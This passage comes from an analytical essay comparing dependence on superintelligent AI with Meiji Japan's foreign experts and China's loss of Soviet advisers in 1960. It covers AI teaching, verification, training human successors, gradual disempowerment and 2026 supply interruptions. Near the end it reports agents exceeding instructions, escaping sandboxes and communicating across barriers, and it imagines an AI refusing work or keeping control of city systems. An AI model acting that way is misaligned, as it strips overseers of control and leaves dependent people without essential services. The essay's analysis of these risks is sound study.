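| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5, out of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7, out of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5, out of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7, out of 16 |

In total, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. In one of the early puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance that would allow a queen sacrifice several moves later. The grandmaster chose a more natural bishop move, but understood the point once he saw the calculation. He missed all four puzzles on that idea before the lesson, and found AlphaZero's move in two of the four new ones afterwards. The lessons didn't always work. With another idea, a grandmaster found the right move before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

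This evidence is encouraging but limited. The study had no comparison group, so the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to expect strange moves. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. They had also removed the ideas that looked hardest to teach, so the results show only that some of the best players in the world could learn some of AlphaZero's ideas.

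The evidence from Go, an East Asian board game, covers far more people. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a later superhuman program, to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the best move available. The quality of human play hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply.

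Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the computer's moves. The roughly 60 per cent of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice had also improved. So had moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game had reached a position that no earlier game in the data contained. Players also left familiar sequences earlier. Before 2016, a move that created a position not seen in earlier games was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' index of quality, but afterwards the gap was only about 0.09 points.

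Shin and colleagues' study was observational and covered only the first 60 moves of each game, but a sudden improvement after six flat decades is hard to explain without AI. In chess and Go, people learned enough from AI to play better than earlier generations, but not enough to catch up with it. A society in the same position could do without AI for tasks where it was enough to perform somewhat better than people used to.

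### Getting the AI to teach

A superintelligent AI could be a far better teacher than the hired foreigners were. The Meiji government had to pay for dictionaries and translations before most Japanese could read about Western machines. An AI could write a manual for any trade in any language, answer each reader's questions about it, and teach millions of people at once without an interpreter.

People can have an expert system without learning much from it, as Go players found. According to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), professional play improved little in the nineteen months after AlphaGo's victory. The gap between human and AI moves narrowed clearly only after October 2017, when volunteers released Leela Zero, a strong Go program that anyone could run. Similar programs and teaching tools followed. Before these programs, players could mostly just study AlphaGo's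 finished games. Afterwards, they could test their own ideas and see the predicted replies.

The study concludes that players improved because they gained access to the AI's reasoning. But they may have needed more than a year to absorb AlphaGo's style, in which case they would have improved around then anyway. The study's explanation does fit the Chinese steelworks, where Soviet machines without Soviet teachers gave only a temporary advantage.

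The owners of an AI might have reasons to limit what it teaches, just as Moscow limited what its missile specialists taught in China. A company that makes its money selling an AI's work would gain little from teaching customers to manage without it. A government might also forbid lessons that could help someone build a weapon. Even a helpful system could leave its methods obscure. AlphaZero's ideas, for example, became lessons only after researchers had extracted them.

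People would also have to make the effort to learn. Yamao's engineering students worked for six years because they expected posts at the end. Go professionals also had a strong reason to study, because their tournaments are for human players. But most customers who want a bridge or a tax return don't care whether a person produced it. Carvalho worries that competition with AI could lead people to invest less in learning skills and leave them with fewer successful people to imitate. The worry is reasonable, though he presents it as part of an unlikely catastrophe and not as a forecast.

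### Checking work that nobody could have produced

People can sometimes check work they could not have done themselves, and the clearest examples are in mathematics. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant tests whether every step follows from the rules. The part of the program that has to be right is small enough for people to inspect. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof assistant to check a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map. The first proof, from 1976, had relied on computer calculations too long for anyone to check by hand.

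If a superintelligent AI supplied a formal proof, people could trust the theorem without understanding how the AI had found it. They would still have to read the formal statement carefully to make sure it was the theorem they wanted. Outside mathematics, making sure the statement is the right one is usually the harder part. For example, a proof can show that a bridge design will carry a certain load, but engineers have to decide how much load the bridge will need to carry.

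Some work is easy to judge by its results. A Japanese official did not need to know metallurgy to see that the furnace at Yawata was producing too little iron. But if an AI proposed a new railway gauge or constitution, people might need decades to discover the proposal's faults, as Japan did with its narrow gauge.

People might also not have time to check. The company that He and colleagues studied sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the product. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

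The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as AI-written. Pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
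| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The amount of code that no person reviewed grew more than these percentages suggest, because the total number of pull requests had also tripled. If the percentages and the totals are measured from about the same months, people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

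Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse fell slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely than usual to need a quick bug fix. This counts in favour of the new arrangement, since a ministry that checked every calculation its foreign engineers made would have wasted much of their time. But He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures do not capture security flaws or code that becomes hard to maintain years later. The company was also unusually keen on AI and had no limit on its spending, so other companies may have changed less.

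Its engineers could usually have understood the code if they had stopped to read it. People checking a superintelligent AI's work might lack both the time and the understanding. They could ask a second AI to check it, as a Japanese ministry could ask an engineer from another country. This would help only if the two systems were likely to make different mistakes. Two AIs from the same company, trained on much the same data, would be more likely to share mistakes, as would two engineers from the same firm.

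Less human review could also leave people less able to take over. Reviewing code is one of the ways programmers learn how a system works and pass on what they know. A programmer who approves changes without comment gets little of this training.

### Paying for successors

Japan saved money by replacing hired foreigners with its own graduates. If an AI did the same work as a person for less money, companies would have a financial reason to keep it. A company that replaced it with people would pay to train them and then pay more for their work, while its competitors kept using the AI.

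Beginners might be the first to lose their chance to learn. Japan's earliest engine drivers had learned while working as firemen, whom the railway needed anyway, so the railway spent very little on much of their training. If an AI took over beginners' work, an employer would have to create posts purely so that beginners could learn.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found signs that this may already be happening. They used American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three.

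For every 100 young workers in 2022, the exposed jobs would have had 110 if they had kept pace. They had 89, a gap of 19 per cent. In July 2025 the gap was 15 per cent. Employers had mainly hired fewer young people, and had not dismissed many more. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to carry out tasks for them, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

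*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests in its summary a reason for the difference between age groups. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which textbooks can teach, while experienced workers gained ground in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from mentors. A Meiji engineer needed both, and Dyer's students spent years in the ministry's works acquiring tacit knowledge. Beginners cannot get practical experience if employers want only people who already have it.

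Other economists doubt that AI is responsible. EIG's *Looking for the Ladder*, which responds to an earlier version of the study, blames the sharp rise in American interest rates. Higher rates make companies cautious about hiring, which hurts young people first because they are the ones looking for jobs. In their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that interest rates affect overall employment but argue that they do not explain the extra fall in entry-level hiring well. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked, which is hard to explain by interest rates.

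Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise other doubts about their results. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education that different occupations require. Some of it opened before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Employers are fairly clearly hiring fewer beginners in these jobs, but it is much less certain how much of the decline is due to AI.

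The effect on the whole economy is also small so far. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and employment in even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4 per cent. But a break in training takes a long time to show. A company that stopped hiring beginners today would still have plenty of experienced engineers in ten years, and might notice the shortage only when they began to retire.

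Governments had reasons besides saving money to replace foreign experts. China paid heavily for its own atomic bomb because its leaders were afraid to do without one. A government that feared depending on AI could likewise pay for human skill as insurance. If an AI could do an engineer's work for $10,000 a year and a human engineer cost $100,000, keeping 50,000 engineers in practice would cost an extra $4.5 billion a year. A rich country could afford that in a few critical fields, such as electricity and water, but would struggle to do it for every occupation.

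The engineers would also need real work. When the Ministry of Public Works ran short of money, Yoshimoto Kamesaburō got a post but only trivial tasks. A government could easily end up employing thousands of engineers who had lost their skills for lack of practice.

### Keeping control

The Meiji government kept control of its foreign experts, its money and its army. Japanese farmers paid most of its taxes and Japanese conscripts served as its soldiers, so hired foreigners could never make the rest of the population unnecessary. Kulveit (2025) argues in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could make people unnecessary, and that they could lose control of their institutions without any AI seizing it.

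The paper, which he wrote with five colleagues, starts from the fact that governments and companies need people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives ordinary people some influence even where they cannot vote. If AI did the work, a government would have less reason to care whether its citizens were content. Politicians would also come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. AI would produce much of what people read and watch, which could make it harder for them to organise in their own defence.

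Each of these changes could make the others worse. A company that kept people in charge would lose to one that did not, and a population with less money would have less political influence to resist the other changes. Kulveit and his colleagues think the loss could be permanent and even end in human extinction. They argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it, and that nobody has a concrete plan that would.

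Roesler, a foreign adviser, wrote a draft that shaped Japan's constitution, but the Japanese drafters knew enough to reject parts of it. If a parliament received every draft law from a superintelligent AI, it would keep its formal right to reject them, but the AI might gain the authority in practice.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls very rough, disputes the argument at each stage:

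- On money, people would lose their wages but would still own the companies, land and computers, and could have AIs invest for them. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than half.
- On culture, AI might supply most of it, but people with money would decide what to buy. Those who chose badly would visibly do worse, and others would learn from their example.
- On government, the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control. There would be few enough of them to agree on a way to stop it.

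The author thinks the more likely danger is that a small group would hold nearly all the power, or that AIs with their own aims would take it. Either seems to the author about ten times as likely as everyone losing control even though AIs faithfully do what people want.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair objection to them as forecasts, but it matters less for a question about superintelligent AI, which already assumes that progress.

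The objection about truthful advice is only partly convincing. Japan's finance ministry overruled Shand's sound advice on banknotes, and Boissonade's warning about foreign judges had an effect only after it leaked. Good advice helps when someone with power wants to act on it, or when enough other people hear it.

Ownership is not a complete answer either. Egypt's government nominally owned its revenues while two foreign controllers supervised its spending. Shareholders who could not understand what their AI was doing with their money would have similar trouble enforcing their rights, although an AI that was honest with them would make this easier.

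If the critic is right and power ends up with a small group, most people would still depend on AI. Francis Aglen could have promoted qualified Chinese officers in the customs service, but he did not want to. A few owners with obedient and inexpensive AI would have even less need to train anyone. The owners could probably end the dependence if they chose to, but no one else could make that choice.

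Some people would not want to end their dependence on AI. The same critic argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to a well-meaning, more capable AI could be a grave mistake. In a comment on Kulveit's paper, Matthew Barnett suggests that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He compares it to the decline of the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, which few people now regret. But the aristocrats lost power to other people. If people handed power to AI and later regretted it, they would still need a way to take it back.

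### An AI like Morel

Edmund Morel wanted Japan to train its own engineers, even though this would eventually make foreigners like him unnecessary. An AI might do the same if it reliably wanted people to stay in charge. It could write textbooks, set exercises, leave some work for beginners, and warn officials when human skills in a field were running low.

A related quality is what researchers call "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to let people correct it, change it or switch it off. In the online discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one participant argues that gradual disempowerment is "exactly the sort of thing which corrigibility would solve", at least in the participant's strong sense of the word. A corrigible AI would not cling to its position as Aglen did. If it noticed that people were losing the ability to correct it, it would have a reason to tell them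 and to help them regain that ability.

Another participant in the same discussion thinks such technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. Countries and companies are already racing to build AI for their own purposes, and the people involved may have less control over the race than they believe. Even an AI willing to accept correction could take its orders from a ministry or company with no interest in training human successors.

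In Japan, Morel's advice mattered because Yamao shared his aim and was senior enough to act on it, and because the government continued the work after Morel died. An AI could make it much easier to train successors, but people would still have to give those successors real jobs and pay them even when the AI was cheaper.

They would also have to know that the AI really was like Morel. Japanese officials could judge a foreign teacher by whether his students learned to do the job without him. The same test would work for an AI in any field where people could learn to do the work well enough, provided they regularly did it with the AI switched off. In fields that stayed beyond human ability, nobody could tell from the students' failure whether the AI had taught them badly on purpose or the subject was too hard.

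## Could a society carry on after a sudden loss of AI, as China did after 1960?

When the Soviet specialists went home in 1960, Chinese workers were already operating most of the Soviet-aided plants, so the departure did not shut down working furnaces. But if a steelworks relied on an AI to run the furnace, order the coke and schedule the trains, losing the AI would mean losing its operators as well as its advisers.

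Most of China's economy had also run without the experts, which would not be true of a society that used superintelligent AI everywhere. Suppose a country has 30 million workers, and its AI does work that would take another 30 million. If the AI stopped, the workers could do at most half of the country's previous work, and less at first, because many of them would be in the wrong jobs.

The government would have to move people into jobs supplying food, water and power. Many of the townspeople China sent to the countryside after the Great Leap Forward had only recently left their villages and knew how to farm, but office workers sent to a waterworks would have to learn the job first.

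### What would remain

Suppose an AI designed and ran a city's water supply. If the city lost the AI, it would still have its pipes, pumps, drawings and ordinary software, and perhaps some engineers who remembered running the supply themselves.

- **Operating:** Any ordinary control program the AI had written would keep running, as Soviet machines did in China. But if the AI itself decided every hour which pumps to use, people would have to take over at once. They could probably manage with simple rules and some waste, provided the pumps had manual controls.
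- **Repairing:** Manuals would help if the AI had written them for people. The city might still run out of spare parts, as the CIA expected Chinese factories to, especially if AI ran the factories that made them. Faulty software needs no spare parts, but someone has to understand it. The programmers He and colleagues studied had merged many AI-written changes that no person had reviewed, and would have had to start by reading them.
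- **Copying:** Software costs almost nothing to copy. A second waterworks would need builders and suppliers who could also work without the AI.
- **Designing:** Engineers who had learned their work before AI took it over could do what Western-trained scientists did for China's bomb programme, but the youngest of them would retire within about forty years.

In 1960 China could mostly keep operating what it had, but it was weak at design. A society whose AI did the daily work might have the opposite problem, because a few universities could keep design skills alive but could not keep thousands of operators in practice.

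### Three interruptions in 2026

Three interruptions in 2026 provide evidence of how people lose access to AI and what they do next. The evidence is small-scale because today's AI systems are not superintelligent and their users can fall back on rival models and human staff.

The closest parallel to 1960 began on 12 June, when the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models that the American company Anthropic had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order immediately barred foreign nationals from using the models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. The German broadcaster DW reports that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

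The government acted after Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including some from rival companies, could identify the same weaknesses. Some American organisations had permission to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

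The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so customers could go back to one of those or use a competitor's. Anthropic does not report how many did so. Few could have reorganised their work around a model that was three days old, and the same order could have done far more damage after several years of use. Fable 5 also came back with a stricter filter, which interrupted harmless programming work more often and passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

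For customers outside the United States, a foreign government had made the decision without warning, as Moscow did in 1960. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

The second case ended without a cutoff. Cursor is a programming tool that offers models from several companies. Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, and two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that Musk's businesses had broken contracts before and that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms. It proposed a shutoff on 12 November, giving eleven weeks' notice, the longest its contract allowed. Until then it would supply existing models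 but no new ones.

Cursor's users could prepare by paying OpenAI directly and connecting that account to Cursor, installing OpenAI's own extension, or switching to another company's model, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). A direct account would not have worked with some features, such as automatic code completion. But the potential loss was small, because OpenAI accounted for only about 5 per cent of Cursor's model traffic, according to Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic promised more computing power for its Claude models in Cursor.

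In the end nobody had to switch, because OpenAI extended access when the deadline came and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The agreement added protections for OpenAI and included its newest models, which Cursor had been due to go without. Khrushchev had refused when China asked him to reconsider, but OpenAI and SpaceX had eleven weeks to negotiate and both stood to gain from a deal.

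OpenAI's pause in September mainly affected its own researchers. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted training, evaluation and "tool-based use" of its most capable models after an AI agent in training bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Tool use means letting a model operate other software, so customers might have expected to lose it too. But ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training and "internal inference" on 1 October, which suggests that the pause covered only its own use of the models.

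OpenAI still used AI during the pause. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the faults the agents found before restarting training. A society that had stopped using an AI because it was unsafe might likewise need AI to tell when it was safe to start again.

Suppliers also routinely withdraw older models. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists dozens of them, usually with the retirement date and the supplier's recommended replacement. After that date, requests to most of these models fail, though Google sends some requests to a newer model that may behave differently. This resembles a Meiji contract that lapsed once a successor was ready, except that the supplier chooses the date.

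### Would several suppliers protect people as rival nations protected Japan?

Japan's foreign experts came from countries whose governments competed with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic compete too, but both are American. DW reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. Decisions in Washington could therefore have prevented a foreign customer with contracts at both companies from using either one's latest model.

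Chinese companies offer alternative models that Washington does not control, though it can discourage Americans from using them. Cursor built one of its own models on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* cites a congressional report that Cursor told two committees it would consider phasing out such models. The report also recommends banning Chinese models from federal computer systems.

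Companies could also act together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed with his staff a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival companies. The pause would have slowed the development of new models but left existing ones running, and Altman might not have persuaded his competitors. Still, if companies can agree to stop developing a dangerous system, they could also agree to stop selling one.

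Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious it is when someone bypasses a model's safeguards. Agreed standards could prevent arbitrary suspensions like the one in June, but they could also lead several companies to restrict their models at the same time.

Competing AI suppliers might fail at the same time without coordinating. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web's software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could have used the flaw to run their own programs on affected machines. Several AI suppliers could rely on the same faulty tool. Their models may also share weaknesses if one company trains its models on another's output. Engadget reports that Musk has admitted his company xAI used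 OpenAI's output in this way.

The remaining suppliers would also need enough computers. In September OpenAI paused new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its Astra model was straining its capacity, according to Siddiqui. Another company could easily absorb 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic, but it could hardly take on half of a country's AI use overnight.

### Copies that no supplier can recall

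A total loss of AI seems unlikely. When one company withdraws, its competitors can win its customers, as Anthropic tried to do at Cursor. Developers of open-weight models also publish the trained model's files, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run them, and the developer cannot retire or recall those copies.

Holding copies of a superintelligent AI would protect a society better than anything Japan or China had. China could keep drawings of the MiG-19, but they only showed its factories how to build that aircraft. A copy of the AI would be the expert itself, able to repair the waterworks, design a new one and train human engineers even if its original developer had gone bankrupt. If hundreds of organisations in many countries held copies, no single company or government could take them all away.

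However, the best models may not be available to copy. A government that restricted Fable 5 over a few software weaknesses would be unlikely to let anyone download a superintelligent system. Open models might then stay somewhat behind, although a slightly worse model could still run most waterworks. Local copies also need chips, and UA.News reports that the US Commerce Department has announced a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips.

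Countries that kept good open models and the computers to run them would probably still have some AI if a supplier withdrew. But they could lose the best systems for weeks or permanently, and would need plans for doing the most important work with weaker AI or none.

### Withdrawal, shutdown and refusal

All of this protection is against withdrawal by the supplier, where users want to keep the expert but someone else takes it away. This is the only kind of loss that closely resembles China's in 1960. A society could also lose an AI because people chose to shut it down or because the AI refused to work.

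People who chose a shutdown could set the date, train staff first and leave hospitals until last, much as Japanese ministries replaced their foreign experts post by post. In an emergency they might have no time for this. Japan's navy dismissed its French engineers too early but could hire British ones, whereas people who had shut down every superintelligent AI because they thought it dangerous could not safely turn to another. Local copies would also make the shutdown harder to enforce, since anyone who disagreed could keep one running. People with no say in the decision would experience it much as Chinese factory managers experienced the Soviet recall.

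The AI itself might refuse to work, and neither Japan nor China faced anything like that. When two of Lay's railway engineers left Japan in anger, the others stayed. Identical copies of an AI would be much more likely to make the same choice, so if a country had stored a copy in case its supplier withdrew, that copy might refuse too. A different company's AI might still help, if its aims were different enough.

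Anthropic had chosen the filter behind Fable 5's blocked requests and could change it, so they were not a refusal of this kind. Some of OpenAI's agents did act without permission in 2026. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that one group went beyond its instructions by finding public information from the American financial regulator and posting it elsewhere on the internet. In later tests, OpenAI set agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, and they escaped and found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. These incidents are evidence that AI can exceed its instructions and get round controls, but not that it would stop working for people.

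An AI that refused might also keep control of the systems it ran, whereas the Soviet specialists left Chinese managers in charge of the plants. If an AI kept control of a city's pumps, engineers who knew how to run them by hand would first have to regain control.
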